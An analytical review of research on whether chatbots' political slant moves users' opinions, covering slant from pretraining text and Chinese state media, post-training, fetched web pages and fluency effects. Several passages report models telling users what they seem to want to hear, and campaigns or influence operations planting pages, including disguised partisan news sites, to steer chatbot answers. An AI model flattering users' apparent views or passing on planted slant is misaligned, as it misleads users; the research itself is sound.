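Very small average effects might still matter if enough people ask often enough. Here is a hypothetical case. In one month, 6% of a chatbot's users ask it about some issue, and its slanted answer moves each of them two points on a scale from 0 to 100. The other 94% don't move at all, so the average moves 0.06 × 2 = 0.12 points. (The 6% resembles Anthropic's 5.75%, but that figure is a share of conversations and covers every political and social subject at once. For a single issue, 6% of users in a month is probably generous.)

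If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the public is evenly divided, a two-point shift is 0.1 standard deviations and would move about 4% of the people who asked across the midpoint, or 0.24% of all users. Most elections are not decided by margins that small, though some are.

Now suppose that another 6% ask every month for a year. The total depends mostly on how much of each shift lasts:

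| What happens to each shift | Average shift just after the twelfth month's answers |
|---|---|
| It never fades | 1.44 points |
| It falls to 40% after a month, then stays there | 0.65 points |
| It falls to 40% of its previous size every month | 0.20 points |
| It disappears within a month | 0.12 points |

In this arithmetic, the average shift is the same whether the same people ask every month or new people do, but the shift per person differs. If the shifts didn't fade, the same 6% of users asking every month for twelve months would each move 24 points, while a new 6% each month would mean 72% of users moving two points each. People probably move less the twelfth time they hear the same slant than the first, so repeated questions from the same people would add up to less than the table suggests.

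The two middle rows both start from the 40% that remained in the British experiments. A single follow-up survey isn't enough to show which row is right, and one total is three times the other. The social media experiment helps a little because it had several follow-ups. About 60% of its effect remained after three weeks. If the effect had kept shrinking at that rate, 22% would have remained after nine weeks, or 0.036 SD. That is close to the measured 0.03, which favours the lower total. But the margin of error is about 0.08 SD either way, so a small permanent effect is still possible.

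These totals hold only if every chatbot leans the same way. If three quarters of the answers lean left and a quarter lean right by the same amount, the average shift falls from 0.12 points to 0.06. With an even split, the average does not change, even though individual users' opinions move in opposite directions. Grok seems to lean right and most other popular models left, so some cancelling is likely in the United States. It is less likely in a country whose government controls which chatbots people can use. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes an exception for this case, because a regime that controls AI development could build its preferred account of events into the technology.

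People who worry about unnoticed drift can also object that the example covers only one issue. Someone who never asks about UBI may ask about rents, policing or a war, and if a model's answers are slanted on all of them, the share of users who meet the slant at least once in a year could be far above 6%. The objection is fair, but wider reach wouldn't increase the average shift on any one issue, and it would move a person's overall political lean only if shifts on separate issues add up.

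### What happens with longer use

Someone who has used the same chatbot for years may accept more of its claims than someone trying it for the first time in an experiment. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. As the days passed, participants felt closer to the chatbot, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness and perceived competence rose about as much whether or not the chatbot had personal information about the participants, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than tailoring.

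These increases are harder to interpret than a difference between randomly assigned groups, because Akbulut and colleagues compared the same people on different days and no group went without a chatbot. They also analysed only people who finished all five sessions. About one in ten dropped out, and people who found the advice useless may have been more likely to leave. The study didn't measure political opinions either, and willingness to take advice about an argument with a sister may not carry over to views on taxation.

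Velez and colleagues estimated that stealth persuasion on politics had an effect of 0.060 SD among people who trusted their assistant before the persuasion began, compared with 0.021 SD among those who did not. We would expect a difference in this direction if trust makes people more receptive, but it could easily be due to chance.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and reported before and after whether they would choose an AI or a person to talk to about personal problems. A similar month-long trial could measure political opinions. None of these trials provides the evidence that the argument about compounding needs, because none gave people chatbots with different default slants and then followed their views for months on subjects they had raised themselves.

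## Whether the slant comes from the training text

If a chatbot's default answers do shift opinions, the direction of the shift depends on where their slant comes from. It could come from the pretraining text, from the example answers and ratings in post-training, from the system prompt, or from web pages that the software fetches when someone asks a question. To separate them, researchers have to change one source and keep the others fixed:

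- Pretraining text: train copies of a model on different text and compare their answers.
- Post-training: put the same questions to the model before and after each stage.
- System prompt: run the same model with and without it.
- Retrieved pages: turn web search off, or edit a page and ask again.

The effects of system prompts and retrieved pages are easy to test. An edit to Grok's instructions in May 2025 was an unintended test, because the model stayed the same and its answers changed within hours. The effect of pretraining is much harder to test. Training a large commercial model takes months and costs millions of dollars, and most companies publish neither their data nor the model as it was before post-training. Researchers therefore experiment on small open models and look for indirect signs of the effect in commercial ones.

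### Adding slanted text to a small model

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the pretraining test by further pretraining two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire mostly moved towards the side that had written the text, though often not far. The slant also affected how well the models detected hate speech and misinformation.

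Feng and colleagues chose the slanted text themselves. Waight, Yang and colleagues instead looked for slanted text already in real training data. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), reports six studies that focus on China, where the government's contribution is unusually easy to trace. They had 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts and another 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call all of this material state-coordinated.

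The researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models, for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese pages (1.64%) did. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the matching pages.

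The matching pages outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio overstates the state's share, because it includes state-coordinated text on any site but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of GPT-4o or Claude, so the researchers tested whether these models had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. They picked 1,000 such phrases, each 20 words long, gave each model the first ten words, and checked how closely its continuation matched the rest. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which was at least as often as they did for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. Their training data very probably included this text, although that alone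 doesn't mean it affected the opinions in their answers.

For that, the researchers needed an experiment. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX.

They then gave every version the same post-training in English and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. For each question, GPT-4o picked whether the retrained model's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the retrained model's answer about half the time. With only 6,400 scripted articles added, it picked the retrained model's answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of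 text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country.

This is strong evidence that scripted text can cause slant. The comparison with other state-controlled news is especially useful because those articles were in the same language and covered similar topics. The slant also remained after English post-training. But the 80% measures how often an answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer sentence counts as much as a complete reversal.

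The same 6,400 articles could have a much smaller effect on a commercial model, because they would be scattered among a vast number of other pages. The model in the experiment was trained on them at the end of its pretraining, and Waight and colleagues note that later text probably has more influence than earlier text. The articles were also a large part of all the Chinese text the model had been trained on.

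### One question in two languages

The retrained Llama model changed most when the questions were in Chinese, and less when they were in languages that share fewer characters with Chinese, such as Korean. That suggested a test for commercial models, which outsiders can't retrain. If their slant comes from Chinese text, the same question about China should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English.

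Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. They saw both answers in the same language, so they couldn't tell which was originally in Chinese. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce, so answers in Chinese aren't more positive in general.

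When AI judges replaced the assistants, the gap was wider for larger models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The gap also appeared with 822 questions ChatGPT users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, and with 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

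For the last study, the researchers chose 37 countries whose main language has at least 70% of its speakers living there, such as Hungary, Vietnam and Norway. They asked chatbots about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers in its own language were compared with those in English. In the freest countries, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the home language. If the gap arose only because people write more kindly about their own country in their own language, it should have appeared in free countries too.

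These models are now old, but Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies on newer ones and found the same patterns. Across 38 countries, those with less press freedom tended to get more favourable answers in the home language (a correlation of −0.89). The newer models also completed the state's phrases much more often than the older ones did.

The six studies support different kinds of conclusion:

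| Study | Comparison | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search of CulturaX | Web pages and state-coordinated articles | Descriptive |
| Memorised phrases | State-coordinated phrases and ordinary ones | Descriptive |
| Extra pretraining | One small model with different text added | Causal |
| Invented questions | The same question in Chinese and English | Causal for the language, correlational for state media |
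| Real users' questions | The same question in Chinese and English | Causal for the language, correlational for state media |
| 37 countries | Countries with more and less press freedom | Correlational |

The differences between languages might also arise because models tailor their answers to the user. A model might have learned in post-training to tell people what they seem to want to hear, and might assume that someone writing in Chinese wants praise for China. In the audit of American chatbots, cues about a user's politics greatly changed six models' survey answers. Two findings count against this explanation, though they don't rule it out completely. First, the home-language gap is missing where the press is free, even though Norwegian speakers, for example, presumably like their country too. Second, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese,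 as we would expect if they had learned from Chinese state media.

This can happen without anyone planning to influence chatbots. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the results are not evidence that AI companies meant to please these governments, or that the governments had chatbots in mind. She adds that chatbots give powerful institutions a new reason to think about the text they put online.

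Comparing models from different countries is less informative than comparing languages within one model. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o did on 99% of the prompts tested. DeepSeek may have trained on more Chinese text, but *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. As *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains, a model's region affects its training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and outsiders can't easily separate the effects of these factors.

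### How much state media there is

There is an enormous amount of Chinese text that China's government didn't write, but in smaller languages a few state outlets can supply a substantial part of the web text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state media in FineWeb, another open collection of web text. The count included independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, but only 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese ones.

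The 0.2% is far below the 1.64% in CulturaX, probably in part because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. Most copies of scripted articles are on other sites. A high share of state media doesn't imply a slant towards the government. State media supplied 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, almost the same share as in Belarusian. All of the state media pages in Nynorsk came from independent outlets.

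Li and colleagues report that controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures use the 2025 labels, which count Voice of America and its sister stations as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19% between 2013 and 2025, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. Most of the recent jump in their share of state media pages happened because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages for AI training.

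Blocking may therefore have an unintended side effect. When a newspaper withholds its articles to protect its business, the outlets that give theirs away make up a larger share of the remaining training text.

### Left and right in English training text

No government scripted the liberal lean that most tests find in American chatbots, so it needs a different explanation. Ceron and colleagues looked for one in the training text of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose models whose training collections did not overlap, and used two other language models to label a random sample of the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

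| Training text | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, preference ratings | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.5 |

The collections contain between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. On a test set of news articles labelled by people, the labelling models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger. The models also labelled 14% of the neutral articles political. That rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since they labelled only about 6% of Olmo 3's main collection political. But even if they mislabelled just 1% of the neutral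 pages there, those mistakes would make up about a sixth of the pages labelled political. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets showed an imbalance in the same direction in three of the collections, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole result.

To find out whether models share the leanings of their training text, Ceron and colleagues took 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare at least three days a week. They gave the models 72 versions of each statement and collected 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement. They used these answers to calculate each model's stance on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment.

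They calculated the text's stance on each of the same issues by subtracting the number of documents that opposed a policy from the number that supported it, then dividing by the total of the two. If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, the stance is 0.2. This gave eight pairs of numbers for each model, with the model's stance on an issue paired with its training text's stance. The correlation across those pairs averaged 0.88, where 1 is the maximum, and ranged from 0.66 for Pythia to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after training on example answers.

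These correlations are imprecise because they cover only eight issues. Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98, and Pythia's interval includes zero. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the model's stances are as strong as the text's. If the text's stances on three issues were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the model's were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation would be 1, even though the model was far more one-sided than its text.

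The most serious limit is that the pretraining collections all lean in much the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Falcon 2's opinions would therefore match Olmo 3's training text almost as well as they match Falcon 2's own. The correlation between models' opinions and their training text fits the idea that the slant comes from that text, but it would look similar if the slant came from another source with the same pattern. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish cause.

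The paper's best evidence that the slant comes from pretraining is that Olmo 3 already leaned the same way before any post-training, when it had no example answers, ratings or company system prompt to influence it. This evidence is limited because pretrained models often fail to follow instructions and give inconsistent answers. Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 showed no clear stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia showed none on four.

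Nobody has shown that English web text caused a commercial chatbot's liberal lean. The Llama experiment showed that slanted text can produce slanted answers, and Ceron and colleagues found that training text leaned left. Together, these findings make pretraining a likely contributor. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to remove some of the left-leaning documents, or add right-leaning ones, and retrain the model.

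### What post-training adds

Post-training could preserve, strengthen or reverse the slant of the training text, and early evidence pointed to a reversal. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 social groups. Models trained without human feedback gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, while the answers of models trained on human ratings were closer to those of liberal, wealthy and highly educated people who were not religious.

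One of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of Americans would. The range of answers narrowed much as in the toy example, where one word's share rose from 70% to 100%, but here post-training was probably the cause. OpenAI had not published the data behind its models, and they may have differed in more than human feedback. The comparison therefore suggests that human feedback changed the models' opinions, but it does not isolate that effect.

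Olmo 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released the data and the model at each stage. Ceron and colleagues found that the model's stances kept the same direction throughout training. The political documents in its post-training data are much more one-sided than those in its pretraining text (the ratios are 6.3 and 4.5). The example answers took significantly stronger stances than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, and the preference data did so on three. The correlation between text and model rose only slightly, from 0.91 just before post-training to 0.96 after training on the example answers.

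In Olmo 3, post-training seems to have strengthened a lean that was already there. Olmo 3 and the models of 2023 may differ, or the surveys may have measured different things. Santurkar and colleagues asked models questions from surveys of Americans and matched the answers to those of social groups, while Ceron and colleagues used European policy statements. We also can't tell from one open model what post-training does in general.

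Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kai Chen and co-authors in which post-training on a small number of ideologically slanted example answers shifted a model's positions, even on topics the examples did not cover. A developer could cause this by accident. If most of the political examples are about climate policy and all of them lean one way, the model's answers about policing might shift as well.

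Ratings can add political slant even when they aren't about politics. Companies often use them to train a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. In *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and co-authors trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. These models tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. Existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones did so more strongly.

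This result links truth with one side's positions, but it gives only limited support to the view that chatbots move users towards expert opinion, because the political statements were often matters of value, which a collection of true and false statements can't settle. The collections may have had a hidden slant, or the models may have learned in pretraining that left-leaning writing and factual writing tend to go together. In either case, a developer who rewards only accuracy may still change a model's politics.

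Grok and GPT pulled in opposite directions in Burn-Murdoch's test, which also suggests that something besides pretraining contributes to the slant. If large collections of web text are as similar as those that Ceron and colleagues sampled, pretraining alone should make these models lean the same way, unless xAI used an unusual mixture of text.

Companies can overcorrect when they intervene at this stage. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, and the company admitted that the tool would sometimes "overcompensate" for diversity. Waight and colleagues class this and the Grok episode as direct control by a developer, as distinct from influence that enters through the training text.

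### Pages the chatbot has just fetched

If a model finished training in the spring, its training text has no information about a candidate who entered a race in the summer. The chatbot searches the web for that information, so the slant of its answer can change as quickly as the web pages do.

The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. When first asked whom to support, a chatbot recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added a page of questions and answers about himself to his campaign website, the chatbot was asked again and favoured him.

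This is the simplest form of the edit-a-page test, but asking a question once before the edit and once after can't prove that the edit changed the answer, because the same question can get different answers on the same afternoon. A proper test would ask many times before and after the edit, and would also track answers about a similar candidate whose website had not changed.

Still, text published online can reach chatbots' answers. Caucus AI, a company that studies chatbots' answers for political clients, found that new text on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. When it asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, all of them repeated her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom." The company doesn't know why chatbots repeat that slogan but not others.

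An industry called answer engine optimisation now sells advice on how to appear in chatbots' answers. CampSight, a tool from a progressive group that recruits young candidates, recommends rewriting campaign websites, updating Wikipedia and posting on Reddit. Jordan Haines, the group's chief technology officer, told WTOP for *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) that chatbots are "doing traditional search". A campaign therefore has to appear in ordinary search results first and then supply text that a chatbot can easily turn into a story about the race.

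Most of this is ordinary campaigning, but it becomes deceptive when the publisher hides who is behind the text. Two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote in *Politico Magazine* in September 2026 about partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that in the analysts' audit, seven chatbots gave 168 answers, and 48.2% of those cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

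The analysts asked about candidates and issues that the partisan sites had covered, according to SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), which reproduces the start of the article. That figure therefore doesn't mean that half of all election answers rely on disguised propaganda, and a random sample of voters' questions would presumably produce fewer such answers. A citation also doesn't prove that the answer adopted the site's slant. NewsGuard has a commercial interest because it sells labels for news sources.

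In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, an NPR report, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat, Sean McCann, with the most detailed published plan, citing the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon labels its pages news articles, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann. It is one of 37 similar sites, most of which promote Democrats, and NPR could not find out who runs them.

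Huo also reports that Google's products did not promote the sites. Companies can therefore reduce this kind of slant by choosing better sources, without retraining the model.

Li and colleagues tested retrieval more systematically. They asked four models 720 questions about who owns disputed territories such as Crimea, in the languages of the countries that claim them. They varied which articles the models could read first:

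- When a model read only articles from the country whose language the question was in, its answers differed more between languages. The effect was strongest with articles that the country's state media had written in English for foreign readers.
- When it read articles from all the claimants together, its answers agreed more across languages.

Mixing the sources made the answers more consistent but no more accurate, as measured by agreement with Wikipedia. State media reduced that agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Reading Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8, as expected when Wikipedia is also the standard for accuracy. The consistency result is more useful because it doesn't depend on who is right about a border. However, the four models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge sources better.

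A chatbot's answers can be less slanted than search results. Researchers collected answers to about 4,360 election queries in five EU countries and 15 American counties. They found that search engines in Europe mentioned far-right parties more than polls, past results or news coverage would justify. Chatbots' answers were more balanced, though they also seemed to give too much space to the far right and to Green parties.

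Slanted pages have the most influence when a chatbot can find little else. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a small study of chatbots that occasionally cited websites linked to the Kremlin, attributes most of those citations to gaps in the available information and finds little sign of deliberate manipulation. According to Lawfare, some operations do publish false claims mainly to get them into AI models, and little-covered topics are the most exposed. The two accounts are compatible, because a gap in coverage helps both planted pages and ordinary bad ones. Few reporters cover elections for judges and state legislators, so a candidate's own website, or a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, may be most of what a chatbot can find about them.

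## Whether fluency itself makes slanted text believable

Chatbot answers nearly always read smoothly, whatever the source of their slant. The argument that users' opinions drift without their noticing relies on this. If people take ease of reading as a sign of truth, a slanted chatbot answer should convince them more than a clumsy text with the same slant. The idea comes from almost fifty years of psychology research, most of it on single-sentence statements.

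### Repetition, colour and truth

Processing fluency, psychologists' term for how easily people take in information, depends on more than the writing. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list influences such as the contrast between letters and background, the font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

The earliest evidence came from a study of repetition. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) held three sessions, two weeks apart, in which people rated how sure they were that each of 60 believable but obscure claims about topics such as politics, sports and the arts was true or false. Some claims appeared in every session. Participants' ratings of these repeated claims moved toward "true", whether or not the claims were true, while their ratings of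 the others did not change. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways to measure the illusory truth effect. Researchers can compare a person's first and second ratings of the same statement, or compare ratings of repeated and new statements in the same session. Across 51 studies, the effect was 0.39 SD by the first method and 0.53 SD by the second. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 SD after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

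Some of their breakdowns bear on chatbots:

- For statements that nobody can verify, such as opinions, the effect was 0.31 SD.
- For news headlines it was only 0.17 SD, perhaps because people read headlines more warily than trivia.
- When people judged whether a statement was true the first time they saw it, the later effect of repetition shrank to 0.10 SD. After passive reading it was 0.47 SD.

The last comparison suggests that repetition would increase belief in a chatbot's framing more if people skim its answers than if they question them. But Ye and colleagues note that judging a claim's truth early seems to protect people for only about two days.

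Repetition may increase belief for reasons other than ease. *Illusory implications* describes a rival theory in which people at first believe any idea they think about and must make an effort to reject it. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested ease without repetition in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They had 229 undergraduates each judge 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown on a white background in colours that were either easy or harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often.

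This is good evidence that ease matters, because the colour of a sentence has nothing to do with its truth. But the effect was only 0.13 SD, about a third of the repetition effect. It may also depend on contrast. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes a hypothesis that an easy statement seems truer when it unexpectedly follows several difficult ones. If so, a chatbot whose answers are all equally easy to read would gain little believability from that within a conversation, though its answers might still seem truer by comparison with a badly written web page.

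### Why ease is usually a fair cue

Trusting what feels easy to process is reasonable, because people learn from experience that ease tends to go with truth, according to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. One reason, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, is that there is a single true account of something but many possible false ones, so people probably hear the true one more often than any particular false one. For example, a battle has one correct date and hundreds of wrong ones, so the date that sounds familiar is probably right.

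Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished writing used to be some evidence of a competent author, because it took education and editing. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because it is hard to fake.

A made-up example shows what happens when polished writing no longer takes effort. Suppose half of the people who write about a subject understand it, and 80% of those who understand it write polished prose, compared with 20% of those who don't. Then 40% of all texts are polished and well informed, and 10% are polished and uninformed, so a polished text has an 80% chance of coming from someone who understands the subject. If everyone uses a chatbot to polish their writing, that chance drops to 50%, because both groups now produce equally polished texts. Readers who still assume 80% will trust these texts too much.

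The example assumes that the chatbot improves only the prose. If it also corrects the ignorant writers' mistakes, readers' trust is less misplaced. The example is also about competence, which is different from balance. Good prose was never strong evidence of balance, because a skilled columnist could always write a smooth, one-sided account of the dockers' march.

Readers might also learn to stop treating fluency as a sign of truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, trained people to associate fluency with falsehood. The usual link between fluency and truth was harder to reverse when the fluency came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. People who learn that anyone can produce good prose may therefore trust it less, but a claim they have met many times could keep feeling true for longer.

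### Four things that "fluent" can mean

When people call a chatbot's answer fluent, they may mean any of four things. In an answer about the dockers' march, they would look like this:

- Ease of reading: short sentences and common words.
- Confident tone: "The marchers started the fire", with no "probably" or "according to the police".
- Apparent expertise: exact dates, legal terms and links to sources.
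- No visible author: nothing like the name of a union or a newspaper to show whose view it might be.

Text or speech often has some of these four qualities without the others. A court judgment shows expertise but can be very hard to read, and a speaker can be confident and easy to follow without knowing anything about the subject. Only the first of the four is processing fluency in the psychologists' sense. An experiment to measure the effect of one quality has to vary it while keeping the facts and the other three the same. Reber and Schwarz came close to this for ease of reading, but they used one-line statements about cities.

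In some of the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, the first presentation of a statement included a phrase such as "it is unlikely that", and the illusory truth effect was 0.57 SD smaller. The effect was 0.73 SD smaller when people had a reason to think the source unreliable, for example because every statement in a woman's voice was false. These estimates come from only 7 and 16 effect sizes, respectively. But across all the kinds of cue that a statement was false, repetition lowered belief slightly, by 0.18 SD, whereas without any cue it raised belief by 0.43 SD. Expressions of doubt and information about the source can therefore outweigh familiarity when readers see them, but a chatbot's answer may leave out both.

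### Fabrications that read like facts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can tell fabricated text from factual text when both read smoothly. They wrote short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China or a molecule called "Theanine-B". The false texts matched the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. Each of the 81 participants rated three summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual), and one of the three came with no information about its origin or accuracy.

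Without that information, the fabrications scored 6.28 on average and the true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). One participant reported judging by "how the text was worded and flowed". Zhang and colleagues call this a "Fluency Trap", in which readers keep trusting polished writing even though it no longer takes effort to produce.

The result doesn't show that polish caused the trust, because every text was polished. A clumsy summary of Theanine-B might have fooled just as many people, since someone who knows little about tea has no way to tell from the text that the molecule doesn't exist. (The researchers excluded people with expert knowledge of the subjects.)

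The true and false texts also covered different topics. Among the summaries without extra information, the true one was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha, and people may find quantum computing harder to believe. The sample was also small. Judging by the p-value, true text could be anywhere from about 1.7 points less believable than the fabrications to 0.7 points more. The experiment is decent evidence that laypeople can't easily spot a well-written fabrication, but it is weak evidence about how much fluency adds to believability.

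### A text rewritten a hundred times

For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but different degrees of certainty. The versions ranged from calling the claims speculative to calling them a "mathematical fact". They then passed each version along a chain of fresh copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, instructing each copy to share the important parts with the next AI.

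After 100 steps, the ten versions sounded nearly the same. Their assertiveness, on a scale from 0 to 10, had ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 at the start and ended close to 4.4.

The researchers then showed a cautious text and an assertive one to about 200 people. Each person read either both originals or the versions that had gone through the chain and a final rewrite for human readers. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

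| | Cautious, original | Cautious, rewritten | Assertive, original | Assertive, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Level of confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would share the text | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

A confident tone can't explain the whole gain in credibility, because the assertive text became more credible even as its tone became less confident. The two originals stated the same facts, but readers rated the assertive one slightly less credible and somewhat more convincing than the cautious one. Readers seem to have preferred moderate confidence.

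But both originals were extreme, and few people write about sweeteners in terms of mathematical certainty. A human editor might have improved them as much by toning them down, but the experiment didn't test this. Rewriting can also remove content, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of style.

Although people found the rewritten texts more credible, reading them didn't make people more willing to use sweeteners. Those who read the cautious version were slightly less willing, though that difference could be due to chance. People were more willing to share both rewritten texts, so polished text may spread further even if it doesn't make readers more willing to use the product.

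Ghafouri and Ferrara ran similar chains with other material, and two of them bear more directly on slant. One began with a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries. The chain cut it to about 50 words and kept roughly 9 of its 26 details. Place names and sums of money survived well, but about half of the article's hedges were gone after a single rewrite, though this figure is rough because the article contained only two. This early loss matters more for ordinary use than the 100-step result, because a chatbot that summarises a page has already rewritten it once.

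Readers of the short version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the original, and rated it less informative. Their support for the renovation did not differ significantly.

The other chain began with a balanced text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. After the text was rewritten, readers considered safety more important but didn't change their ratings of free speech, as we would expect from slant through emphasis. But support for hosting the speaker hardly moved, from 4.84 to 4.71 out of 7, and ratings of whether the text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46. Readers therefore noticed the loss of balance despite the polished prose, at least when researchers asked them to rate it.

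### Citations as a sign of expertise

A link to a source makes an answer look better informed even if nobody follows it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. After the model had written an answer, the software cut it to three sentences if it was longer and added zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group, so the links couldn't affect the wording. For some participants, the links came from other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer.

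Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Citations therefore raised trust by 0.15 to 0.2 SD, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance. Participants checked citations, measured by hovering over the links, in under 10% of the answers that had them. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but this may be because doubtful people are more likely to check.

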